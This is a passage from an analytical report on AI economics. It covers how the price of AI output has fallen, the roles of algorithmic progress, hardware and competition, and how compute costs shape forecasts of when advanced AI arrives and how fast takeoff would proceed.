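| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

On both tests, algorithmic progress lowered the price a little over threefold a year, and hardware lowered it much less. The hardware figure is based on the assumption that computing gets 30% cheaper each year. With Epoch AI's newer figure for chips, 49% more speed per dollar each year, the estimate for algorithmic progress falls only to about 3.1-fold.

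The threefold estimate is less firm than the agreement between the two tests suggests. Its 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 for science and from 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. It also depends on counting only models that were better or cheaper than everything before them. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the price of a given science score fell by only 1.2-fold a year, less than expected from hardware alone. They suggest that many developers prioritize other things, such as speed. The narrower sample suits a buyer who always switches to the best deal, but it doesn't show the price trend for typical models. For software engineering they had only 13 data points, and the interval for all models, 0.7 to 32, is consistent with no fall in price.

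The estimate for competition is even weaker. A lab charges the same price per token whatever the customer asks the model, so the estimates from the two tests should be about equal, yet they differ by a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that open and closed models improve at the same technical pace. If closed labs were improving faster, the estimate for competition would include some of the effect of their research.

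Chip rents are a newer problem for the method, because hosts pass on what they pay for chips. The data end in November 2025, just after H100 rents stopped falling. If rents rise 60% in a year while research cuts the chip-hours needed per answer to a third, the price falls only 1.9-fold. Dividing that fall by the usual hardware gain would lead to the wrong conclusion that algorithmic progress had almost stopped.

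### Smaller models that do the same work

Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithmic progress" to cover several techniques. In an earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain that the cost of a token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, the weights a model uses to produce it, because both the arithmetic and the traffic to memory grow with that number. Developers can reduce the number of active parameters in two main ways. They can use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, or a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each token. The Chinese lab DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, which Du counts as an 18-fold saving.

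Other techniques make each parameter cheaper to use. Appenzeller points to storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which gives at least a fourfold gain, but developers can't repeat that step many times. The threefold figure combines all these techniques, so it doesn't show how much came from smaller copies of larger models.

Models can also reach the same result with fewer tokens. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of the problems. The April 2025 model generated 43 million tokens and the December 2025 model generated 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. A forecaster who tracked only token prices would have reported an increase, even though the same result had become cheaper.

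These savings may not carry over to everyday work. Epoch AI notes that distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also expects a minimum size below which a model can't be a good general-purpose agent, however well its developers train it. If so, the price of a given level of capability would fall more slowly as it approached the cost of running the smallest adequate model.

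### The best model costs more to use

While older capabilities got cheaper, the cost of running the best model of the day on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. New leading models were often larger, and they generated much more text before answering. In 2024, for example, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on visual puzzles. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much of it, that answer costs ten times as much.

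Part of the progress on benchmarks therefore reflects higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost per test constant, scores on science questions improved about half as fast. Doing so made much less difference for mathematics and programming, perhaps because training on problems with checkable answers improved the models without making them more expensive to run.

List prices for leading models have moved up and down with no steady trend. The table uses the same weighted average of prices, with three input tokens to one output token.

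| Date | Model | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
| Late 2024 | o1 | $26.25 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $93.75 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $20 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $20 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $16 |

From the first row to the last, the price fell by about 21% a year, but measured from GPT-4o it rose. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's analysis, finds that flagship prices fell and then rose, that budget models also became more expensive again, and that Google's prices have roughly tripled each year.

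In the latest price change, reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen 2026), the price fell from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. The new model also writes up to 30% faster. If the speed comes from using fewer chip-hours per token, it would lower the cost of a token by up to 23%, slightly more than the 20% price cut. But a provider can also speed up answers by giving each customer more hardware, which raises the cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise advertises lower costs, which come partly from the new models writing fewer tokens.

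A list price is only a rough guide to a customer's bill. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it changed only the price of rereading text a customer had already sent, which fell from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens. *Two Meters* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that Anthropic put the saving at up to 45%. Customers on flat-rate subscriptions don't pay by the token, and some complained that the new model used up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) cites a cost of $26.54 per task on a demanding set of benchmarks, which would buy more than 600,000 tokens of output at list price.

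### Many sellers behind the frontier, few at it

Competition is strongest for capabilities that are at least a year old. Gundlach and colleagues found that open models were the best value at low and medium costs, while closed models had most of the highest scores.

Du's estimate of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index for the whole market fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but the index is above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Du had no sales volumes, so the shares are indirect estimates.

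A single newcomer can bring down the price of a new ability. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first full reasoning model. In early 2025 DeepSeek priced its own reasoning model, R1, at $0.55, or 96% less. Du concludes that OpenAI's higher price came from market power, since no company could profitably charge so little if reasoning were inherently expensive. The price gap alone doesn't establish this, because R1 may have been cheaper to run than o1, or DeepSeek may have accepted a loss to win customers. Even so, the case resembles that of the rival hepatitis C drug.

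In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI charged the same prices for their top models, $10 for input and $50 for output (Anthropic, *Claude Fable*; OpenRouter, *GPT-6 Astra*). Two different models on different chips are unlikely to cost exactly the same to run, so at least one lab probably based its price on its rival's rather than on its own costs. Two months later, Anthropic undercut that price by 20%.

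### What a lab earns on each answer

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing give some evidence on serving margins. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. Sacra warns that this isn't a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers. If all of it had gone on serving, the margin before other direct costs, such as customer support, would have been 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third, so these figures are rough lower limits.

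*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) gives a much higher figure. In the second quarter, computing and infrastructure took about $48 of every $100 of revenue. The two figures can be consistent if the 85% refers to serving alone. Serving would then account for $15 of the $48, and the other $33 would have gone mostly to training and research.

Anthropic is unlikely to be selling its output below cost on average. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Anthropic may still lose money on some customers, especially heavy users on flat-rate plans. Tunguz suspects that OpenAI subsidised its flagship for a time, but Anthropic's accounts can't show whether it did.

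The fall in the ratio from 2.08 to 1.72 also shows how scarce chips affect a lab. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. The lab then cut its top price in November, so it did not pass the higher cost on to customers. A slump in demand could push margins down much further. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for its computing even if customers leave. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion. If a lab has idle chips that it has already paid for, it gains from almost any sale that covers the electricity, so prices could fall steeply while the cost of providing computing stayed the same.

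### Fitting a curve to use

Fitting an experience curve to AI output requires data on how much output labs have produced, and no public series covers the whole industry. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) draws on a very large sample of real usage, but it gives the level for only one year, which isn't enough to calculate a growth rate.

The capacity to produce tokens is a rough substitute for cumulative output, since the two grow at about the same rate if growth is steady. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year and growth in computing power at 2.6-fold. The table shows the learning rates that would be needed for this growth to explain the measured fall in price at fixed capability.

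| Growth in output per year | Learning rate if price falls 5-fold a year | Learning rate if price falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6-fold | 52% | 65% |
| 2.6-fold | 69% | 81% |

The capacity figures are from 2025–26 and the price figures from 2024–25, so they match only loosely. But every learning rate in the table is at least twice the 26% for AI chips. At an ordinary learning rate of 20%, cumulative output would have to grow about 150-fold a year to explain a fivefold yearly fall in price.

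Such a fit would produce a high learning rate even if labs learned nothing from serving customers. Suppose chip makers expand computing power 2.6-fold a year, and researchers cut the computing needed per answer by two-thirds a year, regardless of how many answers people request. Labs can then produce 7.8 times as many answers each year. If each dollar also buys 49% more computing speed every year, the cost of an answer falls about 4.5-fold a year. A curve fitted to these numbers has a learning rate of 40%. Because research makes answers both cheaper and more plentiful, it produces Nordhaus's false learning rate again, and the effect is stronger than for chips.

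The timing of price cuts also points to research. Gundlach and colleagues found that closed labs almost never changed a model's price after launch, so prices fell mainly when a new model appeared. In the factory Wright studied, by contrast, the same airplane got cheaper as workers built more of it. On the day of its release, before it had any paying customers, Phi 4 matched GPT-4o's science score at a sixtieth of the price. DeepSeek's market share rose from zero to 13% in 18 months, and its low prices came before its volume. If costs depended on each company's own experience, these newcomers would have started with high costs. But they benefited from what the rest of the industry had published, so this evidence doesn't rule out learning shared across companies.

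Use can lower costs in other ways. PitchBook (2026), another research firm, explains that providers handle many requests in one batch, so a single expensive pass through the model's weights serves many customers. A busy provider therefore has lower costs per request than a quiet one. But that saving disappears if customers leave, whereas experience from past production should mostly remain. Revenue from customers also pays for research, and developers train small models on large models' answers. As in the chemical company's records, research may follow sales even where producers learn nothing directly from production.

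Whether growth in output or research drives the fall in price matters if growth slows. Suppose price has been falling fivefold a year while output has grown 4.6-fold a year, which implies a learning rate of 52%, and output growth then drops to twofold. If output drives the fall, price falls about 2.1-fold a year and is 9 times lower after three years. If research drives it and continues at its own pace, price is 125 times lower after three years. The truth probably lies between the two, because a slump in AI spending would also shrink research budgets. The price evidence favours research as the main cause, but it can't show how much research would continue without growing sales.

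### Which price to forecast

A forecaster should choose the price that fits the question.

| Question | What to forecast | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| What will a task cost that the best models have only just learned to do? | Price at fixed capability, per task | 5- to 10-fold fall a year, with wide error |
| What will a task cost that cheap models have done for years? | The same price, for low scores only | Less than 2-fold fall a year |
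| What will it cost to use the best model? | Cost per task of the top model | 3- to 18-fold rise a year on benchmarks up to late 2025 |
| How much more can a lab get out of the same chips? | Open-model prices, adjusted for hardware | About 3-fold gain a year |
| What will a company's AI bill be next quarter? | Its own tokens and the rates it actually pays | No stable trend |

The first row needs a cost per task because the price per token can rise while the task gets cheaper, as happened on FrontierMath. For the fourth row, a forecaster should avoid closed-model prices because a cut in the lab's profit margin would look like technical progress.

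### Data that would identify the cause

The clearest test of learning from use would track the cost of running one open model, with unchanged weights, on one type of chip. Any fall in cost would come from better serving, and researchers could compare it with the number of tokens each host had produced. Some price falls in Epoch AI's records may reflect such gains. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the listed price of Meta's Llama 2 7B fell from $0.20 to $0.13, and that of the 13B version fell from $0.35 to $0.22, both drops of more than a third. But hosts may have accepted thinner margins or moved to better chips.

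Testing whether experience or research lowers the cost of closed models would require labs to publish the chip-hours they use per token, by model and month, along with the tokens they serve and the computing they devote to research. The most informative cases would be a lab that lost customers while its research budget held steady and a lab that gained customers quickly without doing more research. If costs kept falling at the old rate at the first lab and did not fall faster at the second, research would be the cause.

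## How much forecasts of when advanced AI arrives depend on falling prices

Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability depend on the price of computing. The forecaster estimates how much computing it would take to train such an AI, then works out when someone could afford that much, so an error in the price curve shifts the date. At the growth rates of the early 2020s, doubling the price of computing delays the date by only about three and a half months. The delay becomes much longer once spending on AI stops growing.

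### From a halving time to a date

The best-known forecast of this kind is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a lab could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI's 2022 summary divides the method into two parts.

One half estimates how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide and weighed several guesses, the "biological anchors" of the report's title. Each guess is a number of arithmetic operations.

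| Anchor | Typical operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A neural network that computes as fast as a brain, learning from short, medium or long tasks | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 or 10^37 | 65% for the three |
| The same, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| What all animals' nervous systems computed over evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

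The last 10% allowed for the chance that all the anchors were far too low.

The other half estimates when a lab could afford that much. It multiplies three trends:

- The price of computing halves every 2.5 years, until a dollar buys about a million times as much.
- Spending on the largest training run starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
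- Algorithmic progress halves the computing needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky explains that the forecast date is when a lab can spend as much as the training costs. When he wrote, training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks would have cost around a million trillion dollars.

A simplified example shows how the three trends produce a date. By Cotra's figures, $1 billion bought 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025. By 2050 the price has halved ten times, so a dollar buys about 1,000 times as much. Better algorithms make each operation worth about another 1,000 times as much, and spending has reached its limit of roughly $500 billion. Together these give the equivalent of 2 × 10^35 operations, which is between the middle and highest anchors. The full calculation, with a range of values for each anchor,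 gave a 47% chance that the computing would be affordable by 2050 and a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

Cotra's forecast assumes that the price of computing falls 24% a year, rather than using an experience curve. Learning enters only in the reasons Cotra gave for expecting the trend to last. *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down a 144-fold fall over about 20 years into five factors: 3 from better transistors, 6 from chips designed for AI, and 2 each from spreading research costs over more years, spreading a chip's purchase price over a longer life, and economies of scale. The factor for research costs helps buyers only if chip designers pass the saving on. If they kept it, the fall would be 72-fold, a loss of about 2.5 years of progress at Cotra's pace.

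### The superforecasters' slower price fall

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants, 80 of whom were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
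|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training run in the mid-2020s | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median date | about 2050 | about 2090 |

Cotra's 2.5 years for spending is an average that allows for slower growth later. The 40-year shift comes from all the inputs together, and Hadshar names spending as the largest cause. The simplified example gives a rough idea of how much the price contributes, by estimating when a lab could afford the same 2 × 10^35 operations if algorithmic progress stops after a thousandfold gain.

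| Superforecasters' inputs used | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2050 |
| Price only | about 2064 |
| Spending only | about 2071 |
| Price and spending | about 2090 |

The example matches the full model's 2090 partly by luck, since it uses one requirement where Cotra used a wide range. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress, but that doesn't change these dates, because progress only reaches the same limit sooner. The slower fall in prices delays the dates more when spending also grows slowly, because more of the growth in computing then has to come from falling prices.

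The two sides disagreed about prices partly because the tournament asked for the retail price of a widely used processor, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get and for chips specialised for AI. In the long run they mainly disagreed about whether new technologies, such as computing with light, would make chips much cheaper. Cotra had little confidence in the report's price forecast and called it "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of its numbers. By 2023 chips gave more computing per dollar than either side had forecast for 2024 or 2025, and the figure was outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

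### The input that was wrong

In 2025 John Crox used Epoch AI's estimates to compare the inputs to Cotra's forecast with what had happened since 2020. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Crox found that Cotra's inputs for price and spending were close, but that algorithmic progress was about 200% a year rather than the 30% Cotra assumed. Cotra also left out the lengthening of training runs. Physical computing grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic gains 3.0-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew 10.7-fold a year.

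Astral Codex Ten puts the expected growth at 3.6-fold a year. Multiplying Cotra's trends from 2025 onwards gives about 2.5-fold, so the higher figure may reflect the fast rise in spending that Cotra expected before then. With either figure, algorithmic progress explains more than half of the shortfall.

Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The estimate rested mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Cotra then lengthened the halving time, expecting slower progress on a general AI than on a narrow test. The actual halving time was under eight months. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones. Gundlach and colleagues found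 the same pattern in the price of AI output, which fell much faster for high scores than for low ones.

In the simplified example, replacing Cotra's price trend with the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for AI chips moves the date from 2050 to about 2046. Replacing the algorithmic trend with threefold progress a year moves it to about 2037, but only if the thousandfold limit is also removed, because progress at that rate would reach the limit in just over six years.

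Crox applied the new figures to Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. Davidson's version had moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's inputs moved it to about 2030. Those inputs included faster growth rates and a higher estimate of how much AI research existing models could already automate. Without the higher estimate, the median was 2034.

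### How many months a price change is worth

The same growth figures show how far a given change in price moves a date. If computing becomes more expensive by some factor and nothing else changes, then

delay in years = ln(price factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute).

With computing growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improving 3.0-fold, effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year. At that rate, a one-time doubling of the price of computing delays reaching a given level of effective compute by ln 2 ÷ ln 10.8 = 0.29 years, or 3.5 months.

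A lasting change in the rate of price decline has a larger effect. Price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year. If it stopped improving, computing would grow 2.4-fold a year (3.6 ÷ 1.49) instead of 3.6-fold, and effective compute would grow 7.2-fold instead of 10.8-fold. That cuts the logarithmic growth rate of effective compute by about 17%. Algorithmic progress may also slow, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If it slows in proportion to computing, the cut is about 31%.

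The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take.

| What happens | Growth in computing per year | Years needed if algorithms keep improving threefold a year | Years needed if algorithms slow in step with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trends continue | 3.6-fold | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Prices stop falling | 2.4-fold | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.49-fold | 4.6 | 9.3 |
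| Both | none | 6.3 | never |

The 3.6 and 3.0 are the estimates Crox used for the largest training runs since 2020, while the 1.49 is Epoch AI's figure for all AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. Labs don't pay the average price, and part of the 3.6 comes from longer training runs, so dividing one figure by the other gives only an approximate split between prices and everything else.

Even a poor price forecast has a limited effect on the predicted arrival date while all the trends continue. By Lafond and colleagues' formula, a typical five-year error for AI chips is a factor of about 2.4 either way. That would move the date by about four months, or eight if progress in algorithms depends on computing. Cotra used a single fixed halving time, and Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research criticizing this for making the model overconfident. This criticism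 matters less for the price of computing than for algorithms, where the error was about a factor of 2.3 every year.

### Why prices could still matter a great deal

Astral Codex Ten concludes that the steady improvement of chips "didn't end up mattering very much", because AI seems on course to arrive before that improvement ends. The growth figures support this for the next few years. Falling prices accounted for about 31% of the growth in Cotra's forecast but account for only about 17% with the updated inputs, because the other sources of growth have risen faster than Cotra expected.

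The blogger nostalgebraist argued the opposite, that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. After enough decades of falling prices, a lab can afford even an absurdly large amount of computing. This is a fair description of the model's later years, because between 2025 and 2100 Cotra let the price of computing fall by a factor of up to a million, while spending could rise only about 2,000-fold before reaching 1% of GDP. The dispute is therefore partly about how long AI will take, since spending and algorithms determine the date if AI needs only a few more years of growth, and prices determine it if AI needs decades.

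Growth in spending has to slow eventually. At the growth rates above, spending on the largest run, including the effect of longer runs, rises about 2.4-fold a year. Starting from $1 billion, it would reach $300 billion, or about 1% of US GDP, after six and a half years. Forecasts of when the slowdown will come have a mixed record. An older forum post, *On AI and Compute*, argued that companies the size of Google and Amazon could keep up the trend of the time for no more than about 2.5 years. Analysts then believed the cost of the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months. Hadshar cites later data that put the doubling time at about six months, so growth that fast did not last. But spending kept rising steeply, and Nvidia's revenue was still doubling yearly in late 2026.

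Once spending stops growing, computing can grow only through better price-performance, so the choice between a time trend and an experience curve becomes important. With a fixed budget, production grows only as cost falls, so on an experience curve both slow down together. If world spending on chips froze, the curve fitted to AI chips (b = 0.435) implies that buyers would get 2.7 times as much computing per dollar after five years and about 4 times after ten, compared with 7.3 times and 54 times on the time trend. If advanced AI has not arrived when spending stops growing, an experience curve therefore implies a much longer delay than a time trend.

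### What a slowdown in computing would do to AI's abilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measured ability instead of the brain comparison. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

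Their model has two equations. One makes the horizon depend on effective compute. The other makes the speed of algorithmic progress depend on the computing that a lab uses for experiments, with an allowance for ideas getting harder to find. After a short adjustment, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental computing. If training and experiments take constant shares of the total, the horizon's growth is

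growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research computing

where all growth rates are in logarithms. Here γ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute, and λ ÷ β is the percentage improvement in algorithms for each 1% rise in experimental computing. If growth in computing halves, growth in the horizon halves too.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. At those values, a horizon that doubles every seven months requires research computing to grow about 3.8-fold a year, close to the 3.6-fold that Crox used for training runs. The model thus gives a reason to prefer the right-hand column of the table, where algorithmic progress slows in step with computing growth. If prices stopped falling and spending kept growing as before, the horizon would double about every ten months, and going from one working day to one working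 month would take 45 months instead of 31.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the link between computing and the horizon on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ mainly in how much computing went into them. A single straight line on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after an adjustment for training runs that used computing inefficiently. The evidence covers only these two families, and the horizon seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models.

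They then used OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its computing costs, in which growth continues until about 2028 and then slows.

| Milestone | Simple trend | With slower growth in computing |
|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, half of them done correctly | 2029 | 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% done correctly | – | 7 years later than the trend |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling-off is real, the delays are longer still, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two. Counting human researchers as well as chips shortens the delays slightly, because halving the growth of computing would then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%.

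The slowdown in this forecast comes entirely from a slowdown in spending. The forecast assumes that computing per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate throughout, so a shortage or a wider margin after 2028 would add to the delay. The model also assumes that AI systems won't speed up research so much that a shortage of chips no longer holds it back.

### Measurements from 2026

Data from 2026 can test the forecasting model's starting assumptions but not its predicted slowdown, because OpenAI's projection and the simple trend hardly differ before 2028. One assumption is that the horizon has grown at a steady rate. Astral Codex Ten describes an upward bend around 2024, when labs began to let models reason at length before answering. This reasoning uses computing when a model runs, which Whitfill and colleagues left out of their measure. If the horizon's growth sped up for that reason,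 it depends less strictly on research computing than the forecasting model assumes, and more on the price of renting chips to run models.

The other assumption is that one number describes the horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on large software tasks with easily checked results is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and that more than 100 times is plausible. Redwood, an AI safety group, had expected it to be about four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems shorter than on METR's tasks.

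If the horizon doubles every seven months, a factor of 20 equals two and a half years of progress. In early 2026 Astral Codex Ten put the general horizon at nearly one day, so the horizon on easily checked software tasks may already have been close to a working month. That is three years earlier than the simple trend predicted and seven years earlier than the slowdown forecast. The choice of task changes the date about as much as the slowdown in computing does. Redwood's factor of 20 is an informal estimate, and it doesn't show whether cheaper chips caused the gains.

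### A lasting monopoly and a five-year shortage

The same arithmetic gives how much the price problems that critics of experience curves worry about would delay the forecast arrival of advanced AI. The table assumes that labs' budgets keep growing as before, and that prices afterwards fall at their old rate from their new level.

| Scenario | Price compared with trend | Delay if algorithms are unaffected | Delay if algorithms depend on computing |
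|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller's gross margin rises from 75% to 87.5% for good | 2 times | 3.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Price stays flat for five years | 7.3 times | 10 months | 19 months |
| Price doubles, then stays flat for five years | 15 times | 14 months | 25 months |

The top row overstates how much Nvidia's pricing could shift a forecast date. Servers make up about 60% of the cost of owning an AI data centre, so doubling server prices raises the total by 60% and delays the date by 2.4 months instead of 3.5. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50%, the chip price would halve and the date would be earlier by at most the amounts in that row.

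The 2026 shortage is a milder version of the other two. Completed H100 rentals cost about 60% more than contracts had a year earlier, whereas the trend in price-performance implied a fall of about a third. A lab with a fixed budget that rented all its computing at those rates would have lost four to eight months. Few labs were in that position, since most computing is under longer contracts.

A shortage also limits how many chips exist, which Cotra's method leaves out because it assumes that a lab can buy any amount of computing at the going price. The total computing power of AI chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, while the largest training runs have grown 3.6-fold, so those runs have taken a growing share of the supply or run for longer. If training runs could grow no faster than the supply of chips, effective compute would grow 15% more slowly, or 28% if algorithms depend on computing.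 That is nearly as much as it would slow if prices stopped falling. But rich labs can outbid everyone else for scarce chips, so a shortage may affect the largest training runs last.

Shortages and monopolies would delay advanced AI the most after spending stopped growing. A doubling of computing prices would then cause a delay of 5.6 months if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, or 21 months if their improvement depended on growth in computing. A five-year freeze in prices would cause a delay of 16 months if algorithms kept improving at that rate, or the full five years if they depended on growth in computing, because computing would not grow during the freeze.

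## How much forecasts of AI's growth after that point depend on falling costs

A takeoff forecast estimates how quickly AI goes from doing part of the economy's mental work to doing nearly all of it. Costs affect three parts of such a forecast: how many AI workers a stock of chips can run, how quickly research improves the chips, and how fast factories and robots can build more of themselves. Only the forecasts about factories and robots explicitly use an experience curve.

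### The gap a takeoff has to cross

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned for doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does those tasks.

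Davidson's best guess is that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible. Effective compute grows at the combined rate of software, computing per dollar and spending. The full *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with continuous growth rates of 40% a year for software, 40% for computing per dollar and 30% for spending. At those rates,

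years to cross the gap = ln(gap) ÷ (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.30).

| Assumption | Years |
|---|---|
| Gap of 10,000 times, all trends continue | 8.4 |
| Same gap, chips stop getting cheaper | 13.2 |
| Gap of 10 times, all trends continue | 2.1 |
| Gap of 100 million times, all trends continue | 16.7 |

Uncertainty about the size of the gap affects the time needed to cross it more than a complete halt in chip progress would. Davidson ranks the gap second, after the computing needed to train human-level AI, among the inputs that are both important and very uncertain. At the 10.8-fold yearly growth used in the recent arrival-date estimates, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take 3.9 years, and a halt in chip progress would add about nine months.

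This calculation leaves out AI's help with research. Without that help, Davidson's simple estimate gave a takeoff of about 8 years, and a more careful treatment of human investment lengthened it to 12. Letting AI automate part of the research and the wider economy cut it to 5. When Davidson varied all the inputs at random, the median was about 3 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the model's website, which ranks the inputs by importance, and calls the ranking "a superficial sensitivity analysis".

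### How many workers the chips can run

Davidson starts from a common estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. Nvidia's A100 chip did about a tenth of that and rented for $1 an hour, so renting enough of them to match a brain cost about $10 an hour. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, so matching a brain cost under $3 an hour. Davidson therefore expects AI to be cheaper than a person at nearly any task it can do.

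Davidson says in a footnote that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, though the report does not estimate by how much. The supply of chips would then limit how many AIs could run. This would be the capacity rent of 2026 on a larger scale. If one H100 could do a job that pays $50 an hour, and there were too few chips to meet demand, buyers would bid the rent up towards $50 an hour. AI labour would then cost an employer nearly as much as human labour until factories made enough chips, even if the chips were cheap to make.

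Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy in which an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, factories, chips and research. It calculates the number of AI workers on a task by dividing the computing assigned to it by the amount one worker needs. At the default settings, a worker on the hardest tasks needs a billion times as much computing as one on the easiest. That is 10^24 operations a year, or about 33 H100s running nonstop, which would cost around $800,000 at October's rent. If better algorithms cut the computing needed threefold each year, the cost would fall to about $90,000 in two years. If nothing else were lowering the cost, a doubling of chip rents would delay reaching any given cost by seven and a half months.

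The figure of 33 chips assumes an AI model trained with as much computing as the task requires. An AI model trained with only a tenth of that needs 100 times as much computing to do the work. So the two models differ by a factor of more than 30 on how many chips the hardest work takes, while five-year forecasts of chip prices are typically off by a factor of about 2.4.

### Research that makes chips cheaper

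Both models let research, not production, improve the chips. In *GATE*, computing per dollar (H) grows each year at the rate

growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is yearly spending on hardware research and θ is a constant. λ measures how strongly extra spending speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as chips improve. The defaults are 0.14 for λ and 0.0769 for φ. The model starts with growth of 27.5% a year on $100 billion of research, which is slower than the 49% that buyers saw from 2023 to 2025. Doubling the research budget raises the growth rate only to 30%, and ten times the budget raises it to 38%. Once chips are ten times better, the same budget yields 16% slower growth. Growth slows by a further 20% at that point because the model also has a ceiling, at chips 100,000 times better than those it starts with.

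The ratio λ ÷ φ matters most in the long run. It is the number of times computing per dollar doubles for each doubling of research. Davidson estimated it at 5.2 (range 4.3 to 7.1) from data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. *GATE* uses this estimate to set φ, with a λ of 0.4 for the number of researchers. It then lowers λ to 0.14 because extra money buys proportionally fewer extra researchers, so each doubling of research spending doubles computing per dollar 1.8 times. The 5.2 figure may be closer to the truth once AI does the research, since a lab could then add researchers by adding chips, without bidding up salaries.

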